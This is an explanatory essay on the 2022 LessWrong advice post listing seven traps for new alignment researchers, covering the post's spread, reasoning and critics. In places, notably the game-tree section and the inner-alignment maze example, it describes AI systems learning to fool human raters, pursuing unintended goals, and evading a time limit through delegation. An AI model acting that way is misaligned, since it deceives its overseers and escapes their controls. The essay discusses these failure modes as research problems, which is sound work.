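# The 2022 LessWrong post "7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into"

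## What the post is and how it reached new researchers

*7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* is an advice post for people starting out in alignment research, which is work on making AI systems, especially ones more capable than people, pursue the goals their designers intend. Akash Wasil and Thomas Larsen published it on 27 September 2022 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and decision-making where much of the discussion concerns the risks of advanced AI. The post takes about four minutes to read and describes seven mistakes that Wasil and Larsen often saw newcomers make. It offers a suggestion for each and ends with a caveat about taking the suggestions too far.

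The list rests on what the two of them had noticed. They give no counts and no named cases, so the "(we think)" in the title is a fair label. In their order, new alignment researchers often:

1. think they must catch up with the literature before they can contribute ideas of their own;
2. pursue proxy goals, such as getting better at machine learning, and lose sight of the final aim;
3. assume that if they don't understand something, they must be stupid;
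4. rarely challenge the ideas and frames of authority figures;
5. fail to distinguish intuitions from hypotheses;
6. work on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help solve alignment as a whole;
7. spend too much time on background mathematics and computer science, or on degrees in them.

Wasil and Larsen caution that for most good advice, some people need to hear the reverse, which they call the law of equal and opposite advice. For example, someone can avoid the seventh trap so thoroughly that they never learn the mathematics they need. Wasil and Larsen ask readers to keep this in mind, but don't explain how to tell whether one needs a given piece of advice or its reverse.

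The post also appeared on the Alignment Forum, where only established researchers can post and comment, and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Wasil, who then posted as Akash, published the EA Forum copy in the same minute as the original. The copy has 73 points, while the LessWrong original has 180 points and ten comments. That is a high score for LessWrong, and only one other post listed for that day comes close, with 177. Other LessWrong users were evidently thinking about the subject too. Two asked that same day whether a PhD was necessary or right for them, and a third posted two long write-ups of a course on machine learning safety.

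### The ideas behind the list

Wasil and Larsen wrote for readers who already knew the community's vocabulary, and several of the traps make little sense without it.

A *frame* is a way of dividing up a problem that decides which questions get asked. The post's example is the split between "outer" and "inner" alignment. These terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). In machine learning, programmers choose an objective, meaning a score that the system should achieve, and leave a training algorithm to adjust the system until it scores well. Hubinger and colleagues call the programmers' objective the base objective.

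One can usually think of the trained system as a bundle of learned habits. But training might also produce a system that searches through possible plans and picks the ones that rank highest by some criterion. That criterion is the system's own objective, which the paper calls the "mesa-objective". It emerged during training because a system with that criterion scored well, not because a programmer specified it.

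The outer alignment problem is choosing a training objective, called the base objective, that captures what the programmers wanted. The inner alignment problem is getting the trained system to adopt that objective, since the system's own objective may differ from it.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner problem with a maze. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent may go to the doors, or it may competently head for the red objects. In the second case, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was right.

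This split between inner and outer alignment is conditional, which matters for the fourth trap. As Hubinger and colleagues define it, the inner problem arises only if training produces a system that runs its own search. They allow that developers might be able to prevent such systems from arising, in which case nobody would need to solve the inner problem. A newcomer who hears only that alignment consists of an inner and an outer part doesn't learn about this condition.

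An *inside view* is a person's own reasoned model of a problem. Someone who thinks interpretability research is promising because a respected researcher thinks so has no inside view on it, even if the researcher is right.

A *theory of change* is an account of the steps by which a piece of work is meant to achieve its final goal. For Wasil and Larsen, that goal is to lower the risk of human extinction and of losing the value of the long-term future. A *proxy goal* is an intermediate aim that a person ends up pursuing in place of the final one. For example, someone who sets aside four months to learn machine learning without a theory of change tends to make finishing the course their goal. With a theory of change, they can name the part of the alignment problem they hope to work on, the skills it requires and roughly when they will know enough to stop.

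### Entering the field in 2022

*Resources that I think new alignment researchers should know about* (Wasil, 2022) called AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course that normally ran for eight weeks, the most common starting point for new researchers ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence). It sorted the next steps into independent research, programmes run by the AI safety community, and programmes run by others, such as internships and graduate school.

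Independent research was the easiest to begin because it needed nobody's permission. A person could work through a reading list, study machine learning or write up ideas, and could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund for money to live on meanwhile. Wasil estimated that an application took one to two hours. One data scientist quit their job after getting a grant to work out how to contribute. After about 75 hours of first steps, they were already writing advice for other beginners in *My suggestions on beginner steps in AI alignment*, a sign that the field was young and had few teachers.

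The community's own programmes varied a good deal. SERI MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, gave participants a mentor. Refine, which has since closed, was for conceptual research and emphasized independent thinking. MLAB taught machine learning at an advanced level, ML Safety Scholars taught it to beginners, and PIBBSS took in social and natural scientists.

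Each route had its own risks, and the traps match them fairly well. People who study on their own have to decide what to learn and when to stop, and the second and seventh traps concern those decisions. A mentor with an established agenda makes the sixth more likely. When most people start with the same syllabus, they pick up the same frames, a drawback Wasil noted when he recommended the course.

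Larsen had taken part in one of these programmes, MATS, only that summer, under the alignment researcher John Wentworth. That August, Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022) published *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a survey of what each group in the field was working on, with their own opinion of each approach. Larsen wrote roughly 85% of it, mostly during MATS. Its overview table covers 24 groups and research efforts, most with a dozen people or fewer.

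When Larsen and Wasil published the seven traps, Larsen had an unusually broad view of the field's research agendas and had just spent months among other newcomers, but he had not had time to see how those newcomers turned out. The list is therefore probably good evidence of what beginners were doing in 2022, and much weaker evidence of which habits would hold them back later.

### Where newcomers came across it

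Many forum readers probably came across the advice second-hand, through the summary of the post in Williams (2022), *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (26 Sep − 9 Oct 22′)*. People could also get this digest by email or as a podcast. The edition covered two weeks and included only posts with at least 80 points, twice the usual threshold.

Williams's digest cut the post to a few lines and made its advice stronger. Wasil and Larsen had written that people don't need to read everything before contributing ideas. The digest told readers to contribute as soon as possible, before existing research influences them too much. Wasil and Larsen had also recommended learning a few basic subjects very well and picking up the rest as the work demands it, but Williams told readers to stop studying after the basics and dive in. The digest left out the caveat about opposite advice, which was the only part of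 the post that told readers to be careful with the other parts.

Over the following months, the post appeared in several places where newcomers looked for guidance. Wasil's October 2022 resource list linked to it in the passage on independent research, next to a warning that it is easy to spend a lot of time "learning" without doing any alignment research.

Jakub Kraus ran the technical track of AGI Safety Fundamentals at the University of Michigan in 2022, and at the end he gave participants a document of possible next steps. The public version, from January 2023, lists the post among a handful of LessWrong posts on AI worth reading, alongside Larsen and Lifland's survey and some well-known arguments about why alignment may be hard. It lists career guides separately. Kraus's own advice on how much to learn first was milder than Wasil and Larsen's. He described learning everything before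 doing anything as one extreme and doing something before learning anything as another, and said most people should experiment to find a balance. He also warmly recommended a university course in deep learning.

In January 2023, a LessWrong commenter recommended the post to a newcomer who wanted to know what to read. It was one of five links under "howtos" in a list of more than two dozen, which the commenter admitted was too many.

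Wasil gave the post its most prominent placement in February 2023, when he put it first of eleven items in a reading sequence for junior alignment researchers, meaning people with up to about two years' experience. Wasil, who now posts as Orpheus16, described the selection as cherry-picked and mostly his own writing (Orpheus16, 2023, *Leveling Up*). He wrote or co-wrote six of the eleven pieces, so the top spot reflects an author's view of his own work. The post's score from Alignment Forum readers is a more independent measure. It has 56 points there, the fourth-highest score in the sequence.

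The sequence also shows that Wasil meant the post to accompany a syllabus. It collects pieces on ways of thinking about alignment, and he referred readers to AGI Safety Fundamentals and its follow-on course, Alignment 201, to learn the subject itself.

The post was still in circulation a year later. *A model of research skill* (L Rudolf L, 2024) links to it. The essay is based on interviews with researchers and the writer's own time in MATS, and its reading list has a separate heading for advice to new alignment researchers.

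All of these are individual recommendations. There is no record that MATS or any other mentorship programme assigned the post to its participants, and Kraus's document, the nearest thing to a course handout, lists it as optional reading after the course had ended. The clearest link with MATS is that some of the post probably passes on MATS teaching to people who weren't there. One exercise Wasil and Larsen suggest is the alignment game tree, in which people propose a solution to alignment, break it, patch it and repeat. Wentworth had already used it with the dozen or so people he trained at MATS in the summer of 2022, including Larsen.

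There is little evidence of what readers did with the advice, but *Critiquing Risks From Learned Optimization* gives one newcomer's detailed account from 2023. The newcomer had taken the fourth trap very seriously and had come to believe that the usual advice was to do a lot of thinking alone and develop one's own frames first. This was a problem because they badly wanted to read about existing frames.

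They worked their way out with an exercise. They chose the 2019 paper on inner and outer alignment, wrote down critical questions before reading it (what does this model assume about training, and are the assumptions true?), added more as they read, and then tried to answer them. One result was a short "preface" to keep in mind whenever they used the frame, with a reminder to ask whether the systems in question really are optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues had attached a similar condition themselves.

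While editing the write-up, the newcomer reread the study guide they thought they had been following and found that it recommended reading existing frames and trying to apply them. They concluded that they had either imagined the "usual advice" or "extremely overestimated" how important the fourth trap was. The exercise seems to have been worth doing anyway. But the newcomer had the original post, including its caveat, and still took from it a much stricter rule than anything Wasil and Larsen wrote.

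## The seven traps and the authors' reasoning

Wasil and Larsen put limits on almost all their advice in *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*. Several of the traps overlap. Traps 1 and 7 are about preparing for too long, and traps 3, 4 and 6 are about relying too much on other people's judgement. Trap 2 is about forgetting what the work is for, and trap 5 is about dropping a disagreement too early.

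### Preparing for too long (traps 1 and 7)

Trap 1 is the belief that one must be up to date with the literature before contributing ideas. Wasil and Larsen agree that keeping up is useful, but they object to doing it first. They think many people come up with certain types of new idea more easily before they have read everything, because afterwards it is harder to ignore other people's ideas and frames. They suggest writing down naive hypotheses early.

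To support this, they link to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Cached Thoughts*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, far slower than a computer chip, so Yudkowsky guesses that the brain copes by looking up stored answers for most of what it does. Some of those answers came from other people and were never checked. He tells of a man whose neighbour explained how to remove a chimney by knocking out the fireplace, waiting for the bricks to drop, knocking those out and repeating. Years later the man remembered the method and tried it on his own chimney, and it went badly. Yudkowsky suspects the man would have been more critical of the method if he had thought of it himself.

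This only partly supports trap 1. Yudkowsky also writes that nobody can think fast enough to work everything out from scratch. He recommends noticing second-hand ideas and checking them, which a person can do before or after reading. Wasil and Larsen add the claim that reading first makes the checking harder.

A commenter on *Cached Thoughts* made what may be a better argument for fresh thinking, though it applies to a community more than to one person. If 100 people each recheck ten borrowed conclusions, with no overlap, they cover 1,000. If one conclusion in a hundred comes out differently, they only have to tell each other about ten. By this argument, newcomers' naive hypotheses are worth writing down even if nearly all of them are wrong, as long as the newcomers look at different things and report what they find.

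Trap 7 is spending too long on the mathematics and computer science behind alignment, or on degrees in them. The cost here is mainly time. Such study normally takes several years, whereas the post puts the frontier of alignment knowledge about six months to a year away. The wording there is "I claim", in a post that mostly uses "we", so it may be one author's estimate. Wasil and Larsen do want newcomers to learn a few subjects very well:

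- linear algebra
- multivariable calculus, but only differentiation, since integration seldom comes up
- probability theory
- basic machine learning

They recommend learning everything else when the work requires it. The four subjects are roughly what a person needs to understand how a neural network works. Its layers multiply lists of numbers by matrices, training uses derivatives to adjust those matrices, and a language model's output is a set of probabilities for the next piece of text.

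The post names two reading lists that newcomers try to complete. One comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical work on alignment. An early version, *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, listed courses at four leading universities, online courses and textbooks. MIRI (2014) replaced it with Nate Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, which begins with set theory, logic and probability and moves on to research topics such as decision theory. By June 2022, MIRI had only lightly updated the guide since 2015 and was sending newcomers to other resources first. Anyone working through all of it that autumn was largely preparing for the 2015 research agenda.

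The other list is the *Study Guide* by John Wentworth, Larsen's mentor at MATS. It includes programming, mechanics, convex optimization, information theory, economics, biology and control theory. Wentworth read three textbooks and took two courses on linear algebra, then took two more courses on linear systems.

Neither Soares nor Wentworth tells everyone to finish his list. Soares asks readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away" and suggests learning the basics and then going deep into one topic. Wentworth writes that his guide suits fairly theoretical research like his own and is "definitely not for everyone". Newcomers did use both lists, though not necessarily to excess. For example, *Math Upskilling Notes* (Udell, 2022) drew on both but covers only three textbooks, far fewer than either list contains.

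Wentworth disagrees with Wasil and Larsen about how much to study. In the *Study Guide* he recommends studying a lot, and expects most alignment researchers to recommend less. He argues that if the obviously relevant tools were enough, alignment wouldn't be a problem that nobody understands. The missing tools probably come from other fields, so a researcher should know a little about many of them. The first exposure to a subject brings most of the benefit, because the student then knows what kinds of question it helps answer and what to look up later. This is a problem for the advice to learn things as they come up, since someone who has never met control theory may not notice when it would help.

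But the same uncertainty can also support Wasil and Larsen's view. If nobody knows which mathematics will matter, a student has no natural point at which to stop preparing, while someone already working on a problem has at least some reason to pick one subject over another. The right amount of study probably depends on the work. Someone who wants to build a new theory of agents needs much of Wentworth's breadth, while someone who wants to run experiments on existing models can leave most of it for later. Both would benefit from Wentworth's technique of keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them, so that they work on the problems while they study.

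### Deferring to others (traps 3, 4 and 6)

In trap 3, a newcomer can't follow a piece of writing and concludes that they are stupid. Wasil and Larsen point out that the writing may be unclear, the writer may not fully understand the idea, or the idea may be wrong. They suggest that newcomers ask people they respect whether they understand the idea, then have them explain it, including any jargon, as they would to an intelligent high school student. If an idea keeps failing that test, perhaps nobody has properly understood or justified it. They find conversation about ten times better for this than posting comments. They add that newcomers should still give some probability to the idea making sense and their having missed it.

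Infra-Bayesianism, one of the two research agendas named in the post, shows why both halves of this advice matter. It is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and act when its starting hypotheses don't include the truth. The agent considers a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, warned readers in 2020 that nobody could take it in at one sitting, and they organized a group reading. Their introduction now opens with a note recommending a different one, because the original uses obsolete notation and "is not optimized for pedagogy". Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised for someone to help communicate the theory, which he thought very promising. So a newcomer who got lost in the 2020 introduction had good reason to blame the writing, but much less reason to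 conclude that the theory was wrong, since its creators still stood by it.

Trap 4 is that new researchers rarely challenge the ideas and frames of authority figures. Wasil and Larsen describe people who hear that alignment consists of an inner and an outer problem, or that the inner problem matters most, and set out to solve it without realizing that the split is only a model. Accepting the frame limits the questions they ask. Someone who starts with "how do we solve inner alignment?" may never ask whether to build the kind of system that has an inner alignment problem. Wasil and Larsen suggest treating what one reads as claims and noticing when one is relying on the same frames as everybody else. They accept that some frames are helpful, though perhaps not the best available.

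Trap 6 is working on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help solve alignment as a whole. The post's examples are infra-Bayesianism and Circuits. In the Circuits agenda, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies a network's individual neurons and the connections between them to work out what algorithms the network has learned. Wasil and Larsen think that following such an agenda blindly does little to build an inside view and makes the research harder, because a researcher who doesn't know what a solution is for doesn't know what constraints it has to satisfy.

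Bayesian agents illustrate the second harm. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts its confidence between them as evidence comes in. Standard results show that its predictions become accurate if the true hypothesis is on the list. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that this assumption is unrealistic for an AI system in the real world, because the world is far more complex than the system and contains it. When the assumption fails, the agent may never get close to the truth. Suppose a coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. An agent that considers only fixed biases will keep expecting more of whatever just came up, and each time it will be wrong for longer.

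Infra-Bayesianism is meant to deal with this failure, so a theorem that assumes the truth is on the list won't help, however elegant it is. A newcomer who was told to "work on infra-Bayesianism" without being told its purpose could spend months proving such a theorem.

For trap 6, Wasil and Larsen recommend that new researchers try to solve the whole alignment problem themselves, keeping track of their tools and the barriers that every attempt runs into. They expect the solutions to be bad but the attempts to be useful. Wasil, posting as Orpheus16, later opened his reading sequence with a similar line from Demski, who hoped that newcomers would "help actually solve the problem, not just follow directions".

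### An alignment game tree, worked through

Wasil and Larsen suggest an exercise for this called the alignment game tree, which has rounds of proposing, breaking and patching. The tree below is an illustration and doesn't come from their post.

- Proposal: train a model on human approval. People rate its answers, and training adjusts the model so that it earns higher ratings.
  - Break: the model learns to look good to the raters. If they can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, both earn the same rating.
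    - Patch: train a second model to point out flaws in the first model's answers, and show its criticisms to the raters.
      - Break: the second model also learned from human ratings. It earned nothing for finding flaws that the raters couldn't recognize, so it shares their blind spots.
        - Patch: have the developers plant flaws in good answers, and reward the second model for finding them.
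          - Break: developers can only plant flaws that they can think of.
    - Patch: hire experts as raters.
      - Break: experts catch more, but the same problem returns once the model's work is beyond the experts too.

Both branches have the same problem. The training signal always depends on what people can recognize, so where people can't tell good work from work that only looks good, the signal can't reflect the difference.

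After finding this barrier, a newcomer can ask where any agenda would get information that the raters don't have. Circuits might get it by looking inside the model instead of at the answers. It would have to show whether the model produced an answer because it was correct or because raters would like it. The newcomer can also look for what might prevent this. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and call such neurons a major challenge for their approach. Someone who has got this far has their own reasons for working on Circuits or not, and no longer has to rely on the reputation of the researcher who proposed it.

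Real game trees are messier. *Alignment Game Tree*, which is anonymous and undated, contains seven proposals, some barely explored. One is to let an AI system work for only five minutes with limited resources. The participants object that the system could delegate to another five-minute system, which could delegate to another, and so on indefinitely. They then suggest making the system care about finishing within five minutes, but object that defining this rigorously is as hard as aligning the system.

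Another proposal is for a group of people to supervise an AI slightly smarter than any one of them. A group of those AIs would then supervise a slightly smarter one, and so on up to any level of intelligence. The argument resembles a proof by induction, but someone points out that the systems' values could drift at each step by too little for anyone to notice. Five objections, across three of the seven proposals, start with "How do we know". The barrier is much the same as in the illustration, since the participants can describe what they want but can't check that they have got it.

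*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* discusses a similar method, in which an imaginary "Builder" makes proposals and a "Breaker" attacks them. The method comes from a report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI system to reveal what it knows). *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* recommends treating it as a cooperative game, since both players want the same thing. This is sensible advice for beginners, who could otherwise come to enjoy breaking things more than fixing them. A group of beginners can also break an idea for a bad reason, and the exercise has no built-in way to catch that. It is best to treat the barriers they find as hypotheses to take to someone more experienced.

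### Losing sight of the goal (trap 2)

Trap 2 has two parts. The first is starting projects, often of three months or more, without a theory of change. Wasil and Larsen's main example is learning machine learning. They don't object to it if the learner knows what it is for and when to stop. Otherwise, the learner may keep going because there is always more to learn and each step feels like progress.

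In the second part, people forget the final goal of human survival and a good future altogether. Wasil and Larsen write that the real goal isn't to improve at machine learning, replicate a paper, or even "solve" inner alignment. They suggest occasionally asking whether a project only seems useful, and being cautious about spending many months on a project without a justifiable theory of change.

Wasil and Larsen put an important limit on this advice by accepting that the answer will sometimes be unclear. Someone who won't start without a complete story of how today's work leads to a saved world may end up doing nothing. They are strictest about projects that take many months, which seems right, since a week spent on a bad idea wastes little time and may teach something.

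The remedy for trap 2 depends on the one for trap 6. A newcomer who copies a good theory of change from a supervisor's grant application can answer "why are you doing this?" without understanding the theory. They will find out that they don't understand it when the project hits a problem and they have to decide whether to change direction.

### Letting a disagreement drop (trap 5)

In trap 5, Alice and Bob disagree about whether analogies with evolution are useful for thinking about AI. They decide they "just have different intuitions" and move on. Wasil and Larsen say this is unacceptable in other scientific fields and often ends curiosity. They want people to ask where an intuition comes from and whether it leads to any hypotheses.

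Alice and Bob could continue like this (the details are not from the post). Evolution selected humans for having many descendants, yet people use contraception. Alice takes this as a sign that training an AI system for one goal can easily produce a system with another. Bob thinks the analogy is weak, because developers choose the training data and can correct problems as they appear. They could test this disagreement by training agents in the maze from Hubinger and colleagues' paper, where every door is red, and then adding a few blue doors to the training mazes. Bob should expect a few blue doors to be enough to teach the agent to look for doors, while Alice should expect the agent to often keep chasing red things. The result would give them evidence to discuss instead of only intuitions, though it wouldn't settle what happens with much more capable systems.

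This is the only trap without a caveat, and it needs one. Wasil and Larsen write as if every intuition will turn out to be either a fallacy or a hypothesis. But experienced researchers often have research taste, a sense of which questions and approaches are promising before there are results, and they may be right long before they can explain why. The trap is a good argument against ending a discussion with "different intuitions", but a weaker one against acting on an intuition that one can't yet put into words.

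### Putting the advice into practice

The post has few practical instructions. Wasil gave more the following month in his list of resources for new alignment researchers, on which Larsen gave feedback. He recommended completing AGI Safety Fundamentals in one to four weeks instead of the usual eight, while setting aside time to reflect and write. He also often suggested spending a few weeks on some less common approach, such as studying in depth the agenda of a researcher one respects. He thought people who then chose independent research should usually start by working for at least one or two weeks without much contact with others, so that they formed their own opinions before hearing other people's. He encouraged them to meet researchers afterward and find "sparring partners" to argue with.

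In this plan, newcomers spend weeks working alone only after they take the course, which protects them more from colleagues' opinions than from the syllabus's framing. Someone who takes trap 1 seriously could spend a few days writing down naive hypotheses before the first reading, then compare them with the course material.

Most of Wasil's exercises are written ones. He suggests that newcomers:

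- write down naive hypotheses for how to solve alignment, or a current plan for solving it
- take a post and note which of its arguments they agree and disagree with
- list conceptual or empirical projects that seem important
- describe in detail what they expect to happen in the coming years
- say what the effective altruism community should prioritize, perhaps on the assumption that artificial general intelligence is three years away

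Going through a post argument by argument is good practice against traps 3 and 4, because the reader has to work out whether they are confused or disagree. Writing a plan for solving alignment works like a one-person game tree.

The last exercise is for people who already have a specific problem in mind. Wasil asks them to imagine that they have solved it, then explain what happens next and how that brings aligned AI closer. For instance, someone working on Circuits might imagine being able to read every algorithm in a network. They would still have to explain how they would recognize a dangerous goal among those algorithms and what the developers would do after finding one.

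## The objections in the comment threads and how well they hold

One LessWrong commenter doubted that the post helps newcomers recognize which mistakes they are making, which they need to know to use the list. For traps 1 to 6, the commenter thought the reversed advice sounded about as sensible as the original. If so, a reader can't tell from the list which of two opposite mistakes is more common.

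It is easy to try this out. Reversed, the first six traps could read as follows (the wording is an illustration, not the commenter's). New researchers often:

1. offer ideas without checking whether somebody has already tried them
2. think so much about the final goal that they never get good at anything
3. assume the writer is confused whenever they don't understand something
4. reject established frames before they know how to use them
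5. dismiss any intuition that its owner can't turn into a hypothesis
6. insist on their own plan for the whole problem when they could be learning from a senior researcher

Most people who teach beginners have probably met all six.

One of the post's authors replied that a point isn't worth making if its negation is absurd. He said this test may have come from *Applause Lights*, an essay that begins with a speaker at a 2007 conference calling for democratic, multinational development of AI. The essayist asked the speaker whether a consortium of republics with the usual lobbying would be more democratic than some rebels in a basement whose AI polls everyone in the world and obeys the majority. Hardly anyone would call for undemocratic AI, so the audience learned very little from the speaker's call until someone asked what it meant.

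The test is good for filtering out empty advice. "New researchers should think carefully" fails it, and the six traps pass. But the reversed list also passes, so the test can't show which list to follow. The commenter had asked which mistake is more common, and the reply shows only that the advice isn't trivial. Wasil and Larsen report that they often saw the seven traps, but not how often they saw the opposite mistakes. To answer the commenter, they would have needed counts or at least a comparison, such as a mentor's estimate that 12 of 20 students got stuck reading and three started too early.

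A better defence for some traps doesn't depend on how common the mistakes are. Someone who posts an idea that others have already tried loses perhaps a week, and a commenter will often point out the earlier attempt, whereas someone who spends two unnecessary years on textbooks may hear no complaint from anyone. Even if both mistakes were equally common, it would make sense to warn more strongly about the second. This argument works for traps 1 and 7, but less well for trap 3, since a newcomer who dismisses a correct but difficult idea as nonsense may never come back to it.

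The thread also discussed how to reverse trap 5. The literal reversal would be distinguishing too well between intuitions and hypotheses, which makes little sense. But the version in the list above describes a real mistake, because it would rule out research taste.

### The law of equal and opposite advice

Wasil and Larsen already concede part of the objection in their closing caveat, the "law of equal and opposite advice". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had explained the idea in *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?* (2014), though he didn't use that phrase. Some people need to hear that they are too hard on themselves, and others need to hear that they should stop making excuses. Alexander mainly worries that each group hears the advice meant for the other.

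Alexander's example is Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy, which treats selfishness as a virtue. People who neglect their own needs might join an Objectivist group and learn to look after themselves. Or people who are already too selfish might join and encourage each other, while people who neglect themselves join a charity group and get worse. He thinks the second pattern is usually more common, because it is easier to join a group that celebrates your inclinations than one that fights them. He worries that his own posts suit the average person but not his readers. *You were (probably) linked here from some advice* makes a similar point about blog readers, who come across a lot of advice to start a blog.

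Alexander doesn't think people should reverse all advice. Nobody needs to be told to play more Russian roulette, because it is a bad idea for practically everyone. This is close to the negation test from the LessWrong thread, but Alexander goes further by suggesting that readers ask whether roughly equal numbers of people need the advice and its opposite, and whether they have self-selected into the audience for it. If both are true, the opposite advice deserves at least as much thought.

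By this checklist, trap 4 looks the most doubtful. People who enjoy a forum about reasoning for oneself are probably more willing than most to challenge authority, and some of them need to hear that experts usually have reasons for their views. Traps 1 and 7 may suit the post's readers better, because the post circulated in reading lists, and someone working through reading lists about how to start research is quite likely to be putting off the research.

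The law has its own weakness, which one of Alexander's readers described from experience. When this reader gave up on something that wasn't working, people said "try, try again", but when they kept going, the same people called it insanity to repeat a failed attempt, so they could be blamed either way. Advice that includes its opposite has the same problem. If a newcomer studies too much, they fell into trap 7, and if they study too little, they forgot the caveat, so neither outcome can count against the post. The law also can't settle the matter by itself. *the problem with giving advice* recalls that some of Alexander's commenters thought people should consider reversing his suggestion too.

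Newcomers need a way to find out which mistake they are making. Another of Alexander's readers suggested asking why an attempt failed, such as too little effort or an unforeseen problem, and choosing the next step accordingly. A newcomer worried about preparation could do much the same by spending a week on a small research question and noting what stopped them. If they keep running into the same piece of mathematics, they should learn it, but if nothing in particular stops them, they are ready to start.

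Feedback from other people can also help. Alexander exempted feedback to a particular person from his suggestion, since whoever gives it has seen which way that person errs. Yonatan Cale, who commented on the EA Forum copy, planned to seek such feedback by blogging live for the next few months as he tried to avoid the traps, so that readers could correct his mistakes early. This would help him more than the caveat, provided readers were willing to tell him he had overcorrected.

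### How good advice can do harm

Suppose that 100 people read the post, of whom 60 prepare too much and 40 too little. The advice to start earlier is aimed at the more common mistake. But it appeals most to people who were impatient anyway, so 20 of the 60 follow it and 30 of the 40 do. If each follower in the first group gains a month of useful work and each one in the second loses a month, the result is 20 − 30 = −10. The readers as a whole have lost ten months. (All these numbers are invented.)

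More generally, if a share *a* of the over-preparers and a share *b* of the under-preparers follow the advice, the net gain in months is 60*a* − 40*b*. The advice causes a net loss whenever *b* is more than one and a half times *a*, as in the example, where *a* is a third and *b* is three quarters.

So even a proper count of beginners' mistakes wouldn't fully answer the LessWrong commenter, because the result also depends on who acts on the advice and how much each person gains or loses. If over-preparers who followed it saved three months each instead of one, the net gain would be 30 months. If they still saved one month each, but the caveat persuaded half of the 30 under-preparers to ignore the advice, the original loss would become a gain of five months. This is a good reason to keep the caveat with the advice, but the forum digest that summarized the post left it out.

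The newcomer who overestimated trap 4 in 2023 took the advice too far. In their critique of the 2019 paper on inner and outer alignment, they tried to reconstruct how someone could have arrived at the frame. They reasoned that an advanced AI will probably be an optimiser, meaning a system that searches for whatever scores best by some criterion. The process that trains it is an optimiser too, so it is natural to ask what happens when one optimiser produces another. The newcomer then looked for other ways to divide up the problem, listed humans, computers, programs and the interfaces between computers and the world, and got stuck. They did raise a good question about what kind of mathematical object could describe human values, given that humans aren't pure optimisers. But they couldn't name any other property that matters as much as being an optimiser, and they finished unsure how to tell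 whether they had critiqued the frame correctly or it had permanently skewed their thinking.

This gives some support to both sides. The newcomer read the frame and still questioned it, so reading first didn't make them accept it blindly. But they had trouble finding an alternative, as Wasil and Larsen would predict for someone who has already absorbed other people's ideas. An equally plausible explanation is that alternatives are hard for anyone to find. The newcomer had also already picked up the basic idea from videos, so we can't know what they would have thought of without it.

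### Whether the final goal should guide research

Commenters on the EA Forum copy of the post were more concerned with what the field as a whole needs. Guy Raveh objected to the idea behind trap 2. He thought useful innovations, especially in new fields, came from fragmented research by people who didn't necessarily have a very high-level final goal in mind.

Raveh may well be right about how new fields usually develop. Many people in a field can follow their curiosity, because a few of them will find something important and the others can build on it later. But this takes time, and the delay is harder to accept if, as Wasil and Larsen think, something terrible could happen when the discovery comes late. Even if alignment research benefits from some people ignoring the final goal, a person with four free months still has to choose what to work on, and the chance that somebody else may find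 a use for the work doesn't narrow the choice much.

Sharmake, commenting on both forums, objected to Wasil and Larsen's statement in trap 2 that the real goal isn't even to "solve inner alignment". Sharmake argued that a complete solution to inner alignment would make the remaining problems far easier, if not trivial.

"Far easier" is plausible, because developers who could reliably give a system their chosen objective would know that any bad behaviour came from the objective, and they could start with modest objectives and revise them. "Trivial" is much harder to defend, because a system that fully adopted human approval as its objective would still give the convincing wrong answers that came up in the game tree, and a more capable system would give more convincing ones.

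Even if Sharmake is right, this is a weak objection to trap 2, because someone who can argue that the other problems become easy once inner alignment is solved already has a theory of change.

### Whether newcomers need a broad education

Raveh also thought that innovations came from people with wide and deep educations that take years to acquire. He asked how sure Wasil and Larsen were that their advice would produce a productive field, rather than just more people who vaguely resemble researchers now regarded as successful. He pointed out that many researchers who have made important contributions have PhDs. He added that since nobody seems close to solving alignment, nobody knows how useful it is to be able to engage with existing research without a much broader understanding.

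The PhDs are weak evidence unless we also know how many people with PhDs tried alignment research and contributed little, and how people without PhDs did. Raveh's other point, that nobody knows what will solve alignment, is stronger, but it also means that nobody knows whether the broad education he proposes will help. The uncertainty does support variety in how people prepare. If everyone takes the same reading course and starts work six months later, the field relies heavily on one approach, even if that approach is the best choice for each person separately.

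Wasil and Larsen also want variety, which is why they warn against absorbing everyone else's frames. They worry that newcomers read too much of the alignment literature too early, while Raveh worries that newcomers don't know enough about other fields. A biologist who wrote down their own ideas about alignment before reading other people's would satisfy both concerns. The two sides conflict only over whether someone without a background in another field should spend years getting one.

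Geoffrey Miller, who called himself a relative newbie in alignment, found the post helpful but thought alignment experts tend to picture every newcomer as someone in their early twenties with no expertise in anything. Some newcomers have already had successful careers in other fields. Miller expected them to be much less prone to traps 3, 4, 5 and 6 but to fall into others, such as believing that alignment research would go five times faster if only "these alignment kids" understood the newcomer's pet field. He admitted that he had sometimes done this himself.

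Miller's comment is a useful correction, especially to trap 4. Experienced newcomers may readily challenge alignment's frames without noticing the ones they brought from their own field. They need to question that field's assumptions at least as hard. Those assumptions probably differ between, say, an economist and a moral philosopher, so it is hard to write one list for all experienced newcomers. The objection limits the list's audience, but the list could still be right for the younger people Wasil and Larsen had mostly been watching.

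### How fast newcomers can get there, and how much time they have

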